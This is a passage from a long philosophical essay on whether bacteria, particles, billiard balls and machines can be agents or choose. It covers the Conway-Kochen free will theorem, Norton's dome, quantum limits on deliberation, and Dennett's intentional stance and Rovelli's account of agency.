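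The droplet is the hardest case. In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and colleagues reported loading drops of oil with a chemical that reacts with water to make a soap-like substance. Currents inside the drop carried fresh chemical to its surface, where the reaction kept the currents flowing, and the drop swam. It also moved in particular directions when the concentration of chemicals varied around it. The drop has its own source of motion and responds to its surroundings, but it doesn't need to swim to last. A drop of ordinary oil holds together without any reaction, and swimming uses up the drop's supply of the chemical.

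This view is about things that keep themselves going, and living things are the clearest examples. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so they would have to count a droplet made by chemists as an agent if it had to rebuild its surface constantly and swam towards fresh fuel when its supply ran low. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that their conditions do not mention life, and uses them to ask whether groups of people, or people together with their machines, can be agents.

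### Where agency begins

The American philosopher Tyler Burge draws the line in a similar place for different reasons. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), he argues that action is older than perception and thought. Burge counts a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, as acting because the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way that serves its basic needs. A beating heart also serves an animal's basic needs, but it is only a part of the animal, so he doesn't count its beating as something the animal does. Meeting the paramecium's basic needs is a natural norm, which applies to the paramecium even though neither it nor anyone else has adopted it.

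Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, set a stricter condition in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He thought a thing behaves whenever something inside it causes its movements, so even a thermostat behaves. For purposeful action, the inner state must also cause the movement *because of* what the state means, which he thought came about through learning. A bird that gets sick from eating a foul-tasting butterfly will avoid similar ones afterwards. Its inner sign of such a butterfly now makes it turn away because of what the sign indicates and what happened last time. A bacterium responds to serine because doing so benefited its ancestors, but the cell itself has learned nothing about serine. Dretske's account has the odd result that two birds could be physically identical, yet only the one that had learned would be acting for a reason.

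In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello also places the start of agency later than Burge does. He begins with early vertebrates, which pursued goals, made informed decisions about how to reach them, and monitored how well their actions were working. A bacterium pursues food in some sense, but it doesn't choose how to get it.

The biologist Michael Levin suggests placing systems on a scale according to how best to influence them. Changing what a clock does requires altering its parts, but a thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person can respond to reasons. Levin treats cells and tissues as agents too. In an essay with Dennett, he wrote that agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds", if they can use information to perform tasks, starting with preserving themselves.

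Levin has looked for such abilities in systems that don't preserve themselves. With Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein, he studied simple sorting programs in which each number in a list moves itself into place. When some numbers were stuck, the list sometimes became less sorted before it became more sorted, which they compared to delayed gratification. Watson (2023) treats giving up a short-term gain for a long-term one as a mark of goal-directed behaviour. But a detour alone can't be enough, because a marble released high on a track may climb a small rise and settle in a deeper dip beyond it. Watson adds that the ability can belong to the system itself if the system acquired it through experience, by changing how its parts are related. Neither the marble nor the numbers in the list acquired their behaviour this way.

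Bourrat and Barron agree with Levin that biologists have been too afraid to talk about goals, but think that ascribing goals to everything does at least as much harm. Levin's scale helps people decide how to influence something. It doesn't show that the thing has a goal of its own, since a thermostat with a new setting still keeps to a standard somebody else chose.

### Is there anything left for agency to explain?

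The most thorough attack on this view is *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. It mainly disputes the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne think there is no such capacity. In their view, mechanisms explain how a wound heals, natural selection explains why animals have those mechanisms, and saying that the animal has the goal of healing adds nothing testable.

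They also argue that observers can't tell what goal a thing has from its behaviour. Animals reliably die, and most stay close to the ground, but neither is a goal. Observers also can't assume that the goal is whatever seems good for the individual. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they suffer anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer.

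The antechinus is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that self-maintenance is the only source of an organism's goals. The male's behaviour destroys him, yet it is hardly a malfunction. DiFrisco and Gawne can call it adaptive because it leaves more offspring. But their account, which relies on natural selection, has trouble with a hypothetical working bacterium that chemists assemble from scratch. It would have no ancestors, so natural selection could not have given it any goals, but it would swim towards sugar and starve without it as other bacteria do. Self-maintenance explains this case better.

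DiFrisco and Gawne are less critical of the idea of self-maintenance. They accept that the parts of a cell keep one another going, but think biologists can explain this without calling the cell an agent. They deny that a whole organism causes what its parts do, because nobody can test this claim by changing the whole without changing any of the parts. Riccardo Cuciniello replies that the self-maintenance account doesn't need the whole organism to be an extra cause. Saying that the heart depends on the whole animal just means that it depends on the lungs, blood vessels and other parts, which in turn depend on the heart.

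Their objection to talk of choice uses *E. coli* again. The bacterium digests glucose first and switches on the genes for digesting lactose when glucose is low and lactose is present. Some biologists call this a decision, but DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to say that the cell has more than one stable state and that conditions push it from one to the other. Heated liquids can also switch between stable patterns of flow, so if switching is enough for choice, heated liquids choose too.

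This is a good argument against treating every switch as a choice. It is weaker against the claim that the bacterium acts towards a goal, because the new enzymes help keep the bacterium alive, while the liquid's new pattern doesn't help the liquid persist.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He says agency is something to explain, not a rival explanation. He argues that nobody rejects the idea of photosynthesis because each chemical reaction could be described separately, and that natural selection explains why foxes chase hares but not why a particular hare turned left at a particular moment. His example of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, is weaker. He describes it as pursuing its target, but phages can't swim and mostly drift until they bump into a bacterium.

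The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood it, and that there is nothing "spooky" about agency that comes from physical processes and involves no conscious desire. If she is right, the remaining dispute is largely about whether the word "agency" is useful. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that making agency scientifically respectable requires saying where it fits among physical causes and showing that some explanations can't do without it. Self-maintenance is a reasonable start on the first requirement, but the second remains unmet. Quanta Magazine, though sympathetic to the idea, concedes that there is not yet a theory of agency that could guide research.

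### Does the bacterium choose?

Having a goal is not enough for choosing. Suppose a bacterium tumbles, happens to set off to the left, and keeps going because the concentration of food is rising. It did not choose to go left, because the tumble set its direction at random and nothing in the cell compared left with right. At most, it determines whether to keep going or tumble again, and even then it responds to a change in concentration without weighing the two options.

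The case for saying that a slime mould chooses is stronger. It needs food and has to avoid light, and its response to one patch depends on which others are available. A pair of kitchen scales also compares two things, but neither result is better or worse for the scales. The slime mould seems both to have a goal of its own and to compare options, so on this view it can be said to have chosen the darker patch. Drescher would require more, because the slime mould may respond only to what it is touching and not to any prediction of what would happen if it went to a patch. Anyone who thinks that a chooser must believe several courses are open to it would also deny that the slime mould chooses. They would have to base this on its lack of beliefs, because the slime mould, unlike the billiard ball, has a goal and is sensitive to alternatives.

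## The view that particles choose because nothing earlier fixes what they do

Some mathematicians and physicists say that particles or atoms choose, or even have free will, because nothing that happened earlier settles what they will do. This nearly reverses the reasoning about bacteria above, in which the random direction of a tumble was a reason to deny that the bacterium chose to go left. If the mathematicians and physicists are right, a billiard ball is made of things that choose, even if the ball itself does not.

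The best-known argument for this view comes from the Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen, in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008). They consider an experiment in which people measure pairs of particles, and prove that if the experimenters can freely choose what to measure, then the earlier history of the universe does not determine how the particles respond. Roughly, they say, if humans have free will, then particles have "their own small share of this valuable commodity."

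### Three assumptions about twin particles

The experiment uses spin-1 particles, named for a property called spin. An experimenter picks a direction in space and measures the square of the particle's spin in that direction. The result is always 0 or 1. The proof uses only the pattern of 0s and 1s, so readers can follow it without knowing what spin is. The proof rests on three axioms.

The first, SPIN, is that measurements in three directions at right angles to one another always give two 1s and one 0.

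The second, TWIN, concerns two particles prepared so that measuring them in the same direction gives the same result, however far apart they are. Experimenter A measures particle a in three perpendicular directions, x, y and z, and experimenter B measures its twin, b, in a single direction, w. If w is the same as x, y or z, B gets the result that A gets for that direction.

The third, MIN, applies when the two experiments are so far apart in space and so close in time that light could not get from one to the other. B can then freely choose any of 33 particular directions without affecting a's results, and A can freely choose any of 40 particular triples without affecting b's.

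Quantum mechanics predicts SPIN and TWIN. Relativity supports MIN because it implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two such distant events came first. *The Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2006), which gives an earlier version of the proof, puts A on Earth and B on Mars, at least five light-minutes away. For some observers, A's results are already on the screen when B chooses a direction, so if B's choice could affect them, B could change the past.

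The 33 directions are the symmetry axes of three overlapping cubes. A cube has 13 such axes: three through opposite faces, four through opposite corners and six through opposite edges. The three cubes start out aligned, and each is turned 45 degrees about a different one of its face axes. Together they have 3 × 13 = 39 axes, but six are repeats, which leaves 33. These include 16 triples of mutually perpendicular directions. Another 24 perpendicular pairs have no third perpendicular direction among the 33, and adding the missing direction to each pair brings the total to 40 triples.

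No one can write a 0 or a 1 beside each of the 33 directions so that every complete triple has exactly one 0 and no two perpendicular directions both have a 0. Kochen and Ernst Specker proved the first result of this kind in 1967, using 117 directions, and Asher Peres later found the set of 33. In the proof, each 0 forces a 1 on every direction perpendicular to it, and two perpendicular 1s force a 0 on the third direction of their triple. Repeating these steps leads to two perpendicular directions that must both have a 0.

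### From the axioms to the theorem

Suppose that earlier events do fix every result, once the experimenters have chosen their directions. Conway and Kochen derive a contradiction, in steps that simplify to these:

1. B could measure any of the 33 directions, so the past must fix a result for each. By MIN, these results can't depend on A's choice. The past therefore supplies a single list of 33 results for particle b.
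2. The past must also fix three results for particle a for each of A's 40 triples, and by MIN these can't depend on B's choice.
3. Suppose A measures x, y and z. B could measure x, so by TWIN A's result for x must match the list. The same goes for any of A's other directions that are on the list. Since A's results are the same whatever B measures, they must all match the list at once.
4. By SPIN, A's results are two 1s and a 0. The list therefore has exactly one 0 in each complete triple, and never has 0s for two perpendicular directions.
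5. No such list exists, so the past does not fix every result.

The first step of the proof depends on the word "could". There are 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of choices, and the past has to determine results for all of them only if the experimenters could make any of them. If the beginning of the universe had already fixed which directions A and B would measure, the past would need to determine results only for those directions. Conway and Kochen accept that this kind of determinism is consistent, though they see no evidence for it.

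Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, tries to avoid assuming that the experimenters are free. A computer shows the predicted results for each of the 40 triples in a fixed order, and B stops at the first triple whose predictions break SPIN and measures it. The measurement has to obey SPIN, so the prediction is wrong, and nobody has made a free choice. But this procedure requires predictions for triples that nobody will measure. Someone who thinks the past also fixes what the computer does could deny that there are any correct predictions for those triples.

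### What "free" means in the theorem

Conway and Kochen define a free choice as one that is not a function of what happened earlier. They apply the same definition to the particle's response, and say that their "provocative ascription of free will to elementary particles is deliberate", because the theorem gives particles "exactly the same kind of freedom" as it assumes experimenters have. They also think it natural to suppose that the particles' freedom ultimately explains ours.

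Hermens (2010), in *Quantum Mechanics*, objects that this defines freedom only negatively. It rules out that earlier events fixed the particle's response but offers no other explanation. Hermens points out that an experimenter can also skip the measurement and have a cup of coffee, while a particle has to give a result once someone measures it. Hermens would drop "free will" from the statement of the theorem and say only that the particle's past doesn't determine its response to every experiment that someone might choose.

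Others have found the wording odd too. *Constraints on determinism* (2014), which defends the theorem's assumptions as carefully chosen, calls the line about particles and free will a "curious way of paraphrasing" the theorem. In *Free Will and Quantum Mechanics* (2020), Boughn accepts the mathematics but thinks neither free will nor determinism is clear enough to be a premise of a proof.

Hermens's objection is strong. Free will may require undetermined choices, but it would not follow that everything undetermined has free will, just as voters have to be alive but not every living thing can vote.

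The theorem also leaves it unclear what is choosing. Conway and Kochen admit that some other particle nearby might make the free decision and pass it on to particle a. They say that, strictly, the universe makes the decision in the particle's neighbourhood, and that they credit it to the particle to avoid pedantry. This does no harm in physics, but when a shopper picks a tin, it matters whether the shopper or someone standing nearby made the choice, and the theorem gives no way to make that distinction for particles.

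### Whether chance would do as well

A natural objection to Conway and Kochen is that the particles' responses are simply random. They agree that a coin toss does not explain free will, but they deny that the particles are like coins, for two reasons. First, the twins' results have to match, so the pair makes its free decision jointly. Conway and Kochen therefore call each particle "semi-free". Second, adding chance to a deterministic theory would not help it. They argue that the random numbers could all be drawn in advance, and that this would "plainly make no difference". The particles' responses would then depend only on earlier events, including the draw, and the theorem rules that out.

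Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, show that it does make a difference. They describe a theory of pure chance that satisfies all three axioms. Suppose A measures x, y and z while B measures x. One of these three rows comes up, each with a probability of one third:

| A's results for x, y, z | B's result for x |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
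| 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

Every row has two 1s and a 0 for A, as SPIN requires, and B's result matches A's for x, as TWIN requires. If B measures y or z, a similar table applies, with B's result matching A's for that direction. If B measures any other direction, B gets a 1 with a probability of two thirds, whatever A gets. In every case A gets each row's results a third of the time, and B gets a 1 two thirds of the time. So neither experimenter's choice affects the odds of the other's results, which is the most reasonable way to understand MIN in a theory of chance.

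This would fail if the results were drawn beforehand. Because the tables differ, there would have to be a separate draw for each of the 1,320 combinations. A's results would then depend on which draw applied, and so partly on B's choice, which violates MIN. Chance therefore satisfies the axioms only if it operates at the time of the measurement.

Kochen suggested to one of the critics that MIN should cover the actual result as well as its probability. Goldstein and colleagues answered that they could not see what this would mean in a theory of chance. They seem to be right. When a result comes about by chance, it is hard to say what would make it true that the result would have been the same if B had chosen another direction.

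They add that the case against deterministic theories is not new, since it follows from work John Bell published in 1964. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) traces the free will theorem itself to a 1983 paper by Heywood and Redhead. Hermens defends Conway and Kochen on this point, because the older proofs assumed much more of the mathematics of quantum theory.

In his 2022 paper, Kochen still maintains that the correlations between particles, rather than their randomness, make human free will possible. He speculates that similar correlations in the brain might be a precursor of it. But a correlation only restricts what a pair of particles can do. TWIN requires the twins to match but doesn't explain why both gave a 1 on a given occasion when both could have given a 0.

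### Dyson's atoms

In *Progress in Religion*, his speech accepting the Templeton Prize, the physicist Freeman Dyson (2000) also said that atoms behave like active agents and "make unpredictable choices between alternative possibilities according to the laws of quantum mechanics". He took this as a sign that mind "is to some extent inherent in every atom", and suggested that the minds of atoms, humans and God may differ only in degree. He called this a personal theology, and said that scientific evidence is consistent with it but does not support or prove it.

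Locke argued that because a tennis ball does not think, it has no preferences. Dyson infers that atoms have minds from the claim that they choose. Both assume that only something with a mind can choose, so Dyson's atoms are not an example of choosing without one. Dyson's only evidence that atoms choose is that they are unpredictable. Someone who doubts that atoms have minds can accept all the physics and say that an atom does one thing or another by chance.

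### Goff's particles

In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, the philosopher Philip Goff gives a more developed account of how a particle could choose. He starts from agent causation, the view that a person, and not the person's beliefs and desires, causes a free action. On this view, when Sarah raises her hand to ask a question, she causes her hand to go up, and nothing causes her to cause it.

Critics say that this makes Sarah's action a random event, like the decay of a radioactive atom. Goff replies, following the philosopher E. J. Lowe, that a choice differs from a random event because the person is responding to a reason. Sarah's reason for raising her hand is that she has something important to say. Goff adds that people also respond to felt inclinations. Anushka thinks that she ought to be vegan, but she badly wants the cheese in front of her and gives in. Her eating the cheese isn't a senseless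 accident, even though she isn't acting on what she takes to be the best reason.

Goff thinks particles could be agents of this second kind. He is a panpsychist and holds that mass, spin and charge are very simple forms of consciousness. A particle would feel an inclination to do something and would be aware that it could. It wouldn't understand what it was bringing about, so its option might appear to it as "DO!". Goff claims only that this is coherent and fits what we observe, and that people who already believe in consciousness and agent causation should find it plausible. Its advantage for them is that people would no longer be the only things in nature with a special power to start things.

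Goff argues that particles can choose without making nature chaotic. He relies on a principle about very simple minds, that a creature strongly inclined to do something will do it if it has no contrary inclination, can't think about reasons and knows that it is able to act. For example, a hungry toddler will go for cheese within reach. Particles are free, he says, but "too stupid to do anything other than follow their inclinations". On his view, they all behave predictably because earlier particles produce the inclinations of later ones.

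So on Goff's account, earlier events do make a particle's behavior inevitable. He says the particle could still have done otherwise, because the power to refrain is part of its nature. He compares this with an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could torture children but never would. The comparison will persuade only those who accept that something can have a power it never uses in any possible situation.

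Suppose that a type of particle produces one kind of event 90 per cent of the time and another kind 10 per cent of the time. Goff suggests that the particle might have a single power, to produce one or the other with those odds. The particle would then choose to act, but it wouldn't choose which event occurs. This puts the choice in the predictable part of the particle's behaviour and leaves the unpredictable part to chance, whereas Dyson took the unpredictability as evidence of choice.

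Particles have minds in Goff's view, so they are not mindless choosers either. His view also doesn't imply that billiard balls choose. He says a panpsychist need not think rocks and socks are conscious, only that they are made of conscious things, and the same would be true of a ball.

### A particle that starts moving for no reason

An example from classical mechanics can also test whether being undetermined is enough for choice. The philosopher John Norton described a specially shaped dome on which a particle at rest at the top can start to slide although nothing disturbs it.

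Write r for the particle's distance from the top, measured along the surface. The dome's shape makes the particle's acceleration proportional to the square root of r. If the constant is 12, with distances in metres and times in seconds, Newton's second law gives:

acceleration = 12√r

In one solution, r stays at 0 for ever. But the particle can also stay at the top until some time T and then move so that r = (t − T)⁴. Its acceleration is then 12(t − T)², which equals 12√r, so it obeys the law at every moment. Half a second after setting off, it is about 6 centimetres from the top. T can be any time, and as *LHC card games* (2010) points out, the particle can set off in any direction. At T the force along the surface is zero, so nothing pushes the particle off.

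*Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020) quotes Norton as calling his dome an idealised system and saying that quantum mechanics rules it out in practice. Even on such a dome, a billiard ball would not start moving by itself. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, prove that a rigid sphere, however small, stays at the top if it starts there exactly at rest. The centre of a sphere follows a rounder path than the surface of the dome, and near the top its speed would have to be proportional to its distance from its starting point. It would then take as long to go from a thousandth of a millimetre to two thousandths as from a hundredth to two hundredths. Starting from zero, it would need infinitely many such doublings, so it would never leave the top.

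Each doubling is quick, though, taking about 0.04 seconds for a frictionless ball with a radius of 2.86 centimetres. A ball set down off-centre by the width of an atom would be the width of a hair from the top in less than a second.

Norton's particle passes Conway and Kochen's test for freedom, because nothing earlier determines its departure. But it is a point with only mass and position, so it has nothing that could favour leaving at noon over one o'clock, or going north over south.

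### From quantum uncertainty to the wrong pocket

Billiard balls can't start moving by themselves, but in principle their collisions can magnify quantum uncertainty until it is visible. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a velocity. If the sideways position of a 0.17-kilogram ball is uncertain by 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus, its sideways speed must be uncertain by at least about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres per second. Making either uncertainty much smaller would make the other larger.

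When the ball hits another, a small sideways error slightly turns the line joining their centres, and the second ball leaves along that line. With balls 5.7 centimetres across that roll a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the error by at least 1 ÷ 0.057, or about 17.5. After 12 collisions, an error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres has grown to:

2 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 17.5¹² ≈ 0.017 metres

That is 1.7 centimetres, easily enough to send the next ball towards a different pocket. If the error only doubled with each collision, as Bennett estimated for the billiard-ball computer, it would take about 50 collisions to grow that large. The calculation assumes ideal balls that never slow down. On a real table, friction would stop them first, and vibrations and draughts would swamp the quantum effect long before it became noticeable.

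Suppose that quantum events are undetermined, and that after a dozen collisions on a perfect table the last ball drops into the left pocket. Nothing before the break determined that outcome. But each ball still only rolled where its last collision sent it, as it would in a deterministic world. Nothing in the last ball detected that there were two pockets, and the quantum events did not turn out as they did because they would send the ball into the left one.

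Being undetermined is therefore not enough for choosing. The claim that earlier events left an outcome open describes only those events, so someone who says that the ball chose must also claim that the ball settled the outcome. Steward, who thinks that action requires determinism to be false, likewise holds that an animal acts only if it settles what happens.

### Why a purely quantum system can't compare its options

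Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that neither a quantum particle nor a group of them could choose, in the sense of selecting among options. By their criteria, which are close to Drescher's account of choice, an agent must build a model of the world, use it to work out what each available action would lead to, and reliably carry out the best one.

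Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, for an expected value of (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. The person has to use the same information twice, once to imagine walking and once to imagine taking the bus. This amounts to copying it, which people hardly notice because ordinary information is so easy to copy.

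Copying is much harder in quantum mechanics. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a state called 0, a state called 1, or a combination of the two, written α·0 + β·1. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what a process does to 0 and to 1 fixes what it does to every combination. A machine that copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11 must therefore turn the combination into:

α·00 + β·11

But two real copies of the combination would be:

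α²·00 + αβ·01 + αβ·10 + β²·11

These are the same only if α or β is zero. No machine can copy every unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

Adlam and colleagues call a system purely quantum if no measurement or disturbance from outside has pushed it into a definite state. Such a system can't copy an unknown state from its surroundings to model it. It could take the state out of its surroundings, but then its model would describe something no longer there. It also can't copy the model to try out two actions. Trying both at once on a single copy doesn't help, because the two results come out added together, with nothing to show which action produced which result.

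They then make the task easier by surrounding the agent with as many identical copies of the unknown state as it needs. The agent can now model its surroundings and try each action on a separate copy, but it still can't reliably pick the better action. Suppose its goal is the state 0, and it can either leave a qubit alone or flip it, which swaps 0 and 1. It tries each action on a different copy, and the two results control what it does to a third. If all the copies are in state 1, leaving one alone gives 1 and flipping one gives 0, so the agent flips the third and reaches its goal every time. It also succeeds every time if all the copies are in state 0.

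The agent has trouble with combinations. If a combination would give 0 in three measurements out of four, leaving it alone is the better action and would reach the goal with a probability of 0.75. Because of linearity, however, the agent does a blend of leaving it alone and flipping it, which lowers the probability to 0.625, so it would have done better not to deliberate.

Imperfect copies don't solve the agent's problem either. Fidelity measures how closely a state matches its target, and a random guess averages 1/2. The best possible way of making two copies of an unknown qubit gives each a fidelity of 5/6, which falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. Adlam and colleagues tried four designs on 26 starting states, and each reached the goal with an average fidelity of roughly 2/3. They don't think this level of success amounts to choosing the best action, but they leave open whether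 a better design is possible.

None of this stops people or robots from choosing. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which leaves them in states with fairly definite positions. A system set up for that kind of state can copy it perfectly. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agency needs this classical, copyable kind of information. They do not say it needs determinism, and they allow an agent's selection to be partly, but not entirely, random.

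The argument applies only to choosing in their demanding sense. It would not apply to Goff's particle, because that particle has one option and compares nothing. But it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that particles choose as people do, because the particles in Conway and Kochen's experiment can't hold several copies of a model and act on the best result.

Some theories of human free will face the same problem. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that when someone is torn between what is right and what is in their interest, undetermined events in the effort to decide help settle which they choose. Adlam and colleagues ask when these events occur. If the person is in a quantum combination of intending each action while still deliberating, it is hard to see how they could stop to consider a third action, which would require a new model and new copies. The randomness could instead come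 after the person has compared the options and is still torn, but then a coin toss would settle the choice just as well.

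## The view that choice lies in how a system is described

Adlam and colleagues look inside a system to decide whether it can choose. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead when it is useful for an observer to treat something as if it had beliefs and desires. Some physicists and AI researchers have since gone further, arguing that whether something is an agent depends on how people describe it, including where they draw its boundary or which causes they leave out. If they are right, a billiard ball might count as an agent, and perhaps as able to choose, under some descriptions but not others.

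### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, the player traces what happens in the machine's circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. In the design stance, the player assumes that the program works properly and predicts its move by following its instructions. People predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether they contain springs or batteries. But the best chess programs were already too complicated for this in 1971. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational opponent that knows the position and wants to win, and working out its best move.

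Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a general method in which an observer works out what a thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense in light of both. This works on people almost all the time, and on most animals. Someone who sees a mouse with a cat on one side and cheese on the other can predict which way it will run without knowing any physiology.

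In 1971 Dennett said only that people can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. By 1981 he thought that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He had earlier put "choose" in quotation marks when writing about the computer's moves, but his later view gives little reason to keep the quotation marks.

This is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's view that a program chooses only if it compares its options. Dennett's test can't distinguish McCarthy's two noughts-and-crosses programs, because the one that uses a table makes the same moves as the one that looks ahead. The conflict matters less for harder games, since a table covering every chess position would be far too large to build. Dennett thought his test severely limits what can be inside anything whose behaviour is varied enough.

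### Does a thermostat want the room to be warm?

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature, though he knew this sounds odd. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could use the same device to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it "believes" that something is too low.

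Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It could have an eye that recognises shivering people and an ear that picks up complaints. It could know enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and it could buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job the device could do without being rebuilt, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. Dennett thought that there was "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into something that really represents the world, and that the difference between a thermostat and a person is an enormous one of degree.

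The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter condition. He thought talk of goals is justified only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and physiology alone is unlikely to show what these episodes share. A thermostat closes its switch the same way every time, so an engineer can explain every episode without mentioning a goal.

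This is a good reason to deny that an ordinary thermostat wants anything. But the improved thermostat would probably pass Bennett's test, because it would heat the room in response to shivering, a complaint or a date in December, which are physically very different. Bennett therefore gives a reason to distinguish systems that want things from those that don't, a distinction Dennett did not draw, but does not show that a machine could never want anything.

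### Why Dennett thought the patterns were real

One could object that the intentional stance is useful only to people who don't know enough physics. Dennett discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. The example raises the question of whether people have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

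Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have responded in much the same way. Anyone who doesn't see this has missed the pattern. People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

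In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea of a real pattern more exact. Transmitting a picture of 900 black or white dots by listing each dot's colour takes 900 bits. The picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has found it. For example, the dots might form black and white bars, except for 20 that are the wrong colour. Locating each wrong dot takes 10 bits, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 positions, so locating all 20 takes 200 bits. If the rule for the bars takes another 100, the whole description takes only 300.

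He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Someone could in principle build a computer on the grid out of about 10¹³ cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who didn't know about the chess would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the grid after the next move. Someone who knew could instead think about which move is best. This second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of calculation.

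The same would be true of Fredkin and Toffoli's billiard-ball computer if it ran a chess program. The intentional stance would help someone predict where balls will come out of the table, but it wouldn't help with any single ball on it.

The intentional stance adds nothing when applied to an ordinary object. Dennett pretended that the lectern in his lecture room believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett chose the beliefs and desires to fit what everyone already knew. The same problem applies to a rolling billiard ball. Nobody can say which pocket it "wants" without first working out where it is going, and the equations that give its path are already short.

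Lightning is a harder case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but that a person can trick it into taking a second-best path, which was useful advice for protecting a water pump. Likewise, saying that a ball in a bowl "wants to get to the bottom" quickly predicts where it will end up. Dennett accepts that the strategy works a little even in cases like these. But "it rolls downhill" predicts the ball's behavior just as well, and where the two predictions differ, the one based on wanting is wrong. If there is a low ridge across the bowl, a slow ball will come to rest behind it, whereas a rational agent that wanted to be at the bottom and could get over the ridge would do so.

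### A meteorite as an agent

In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) says that an agent is a system whose own causes have been left out of the description. A gas heats up when it is compressed, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives the air down a mountainside. Someone who studies only the gas treats both the person and the wind as arbitrary outside influences, which for Rovelli makes each of them an agent. Similarly, a meteorite is an agent for someone describing the Moon's surface, but not for an astronomer who includes the meteorite's orbit in the description.

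On this view, a moving billiard ball is an agent for anyone who asks only what it does to the ball it hits. If they also use the cue to explain why the first ball moved, the player becomes the agent. If they explain the player too, the agent is whatever they still leave unexplained.

Rovelli calls the meteorite an external agent, though he doesn't claim that meteorites decide anything. He distinguishes it from an independent agent, such as a man deciding whether to open a door, whose inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. A computer that controls the door is an internal agent, because we could reconstruct its workings. Yet he also says that agency is always "nothing else than ignoring some physical links".

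This may be a useful way for physicists to use the word "agent", but it would be a strange account of choosing. If neuroscientists learned enough to reconstruct the man's decision, he would become an internal agent instead of an independent one, although nothing about him had changed. Whether he chose to open the door surely doesn't depend on how much other people know about his brain. Leaving the meteorite's causes out of the description doesn't give it any options either.

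### A warm body that "selects"

Rovelli mainly wants to explain why agents affect the future and not the past. A collision between two balls can't explain this, because the laws that govern it work equally well backwards. The collision makes a difference to the second ball's later motion if we hold its earlier motion fixed, but we could equally hold the later motion fixed, in which case the collision makes a difference to the earlier motion. We say that the effect comes later only because we habitually treat the past as settled.

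He thinks the difference must come from entropy, which measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can see of a system. Entropy was very low in the early universe and has tended to rise ever since. His model shows how this could produce something that looks like a choice:

1. A warm body has temperature T_a. Around it are N cooler bodies, all at temperature T_w.
2. The cooler bodies quickly share heat among themselves, so they are all equally warm before anything happens.
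3. Now and then the warm body interacts with one of them at random. It usually passes on some heat, Q, because heat is far more likely to flow from warm to cool than the other way.
4. For a short time, that one body is warmer than the rest, and anyone with a thermometer can tell which it is.

Up to the interaction, all N possible histories look the same. Afterwards they differ, and one of them has happened. Finding out which one gives an observer log₂N bits of information. The warm body loses entropy Q/T_a and the cooler one gains Q/T_w, which is more, so the total rises by:

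ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a

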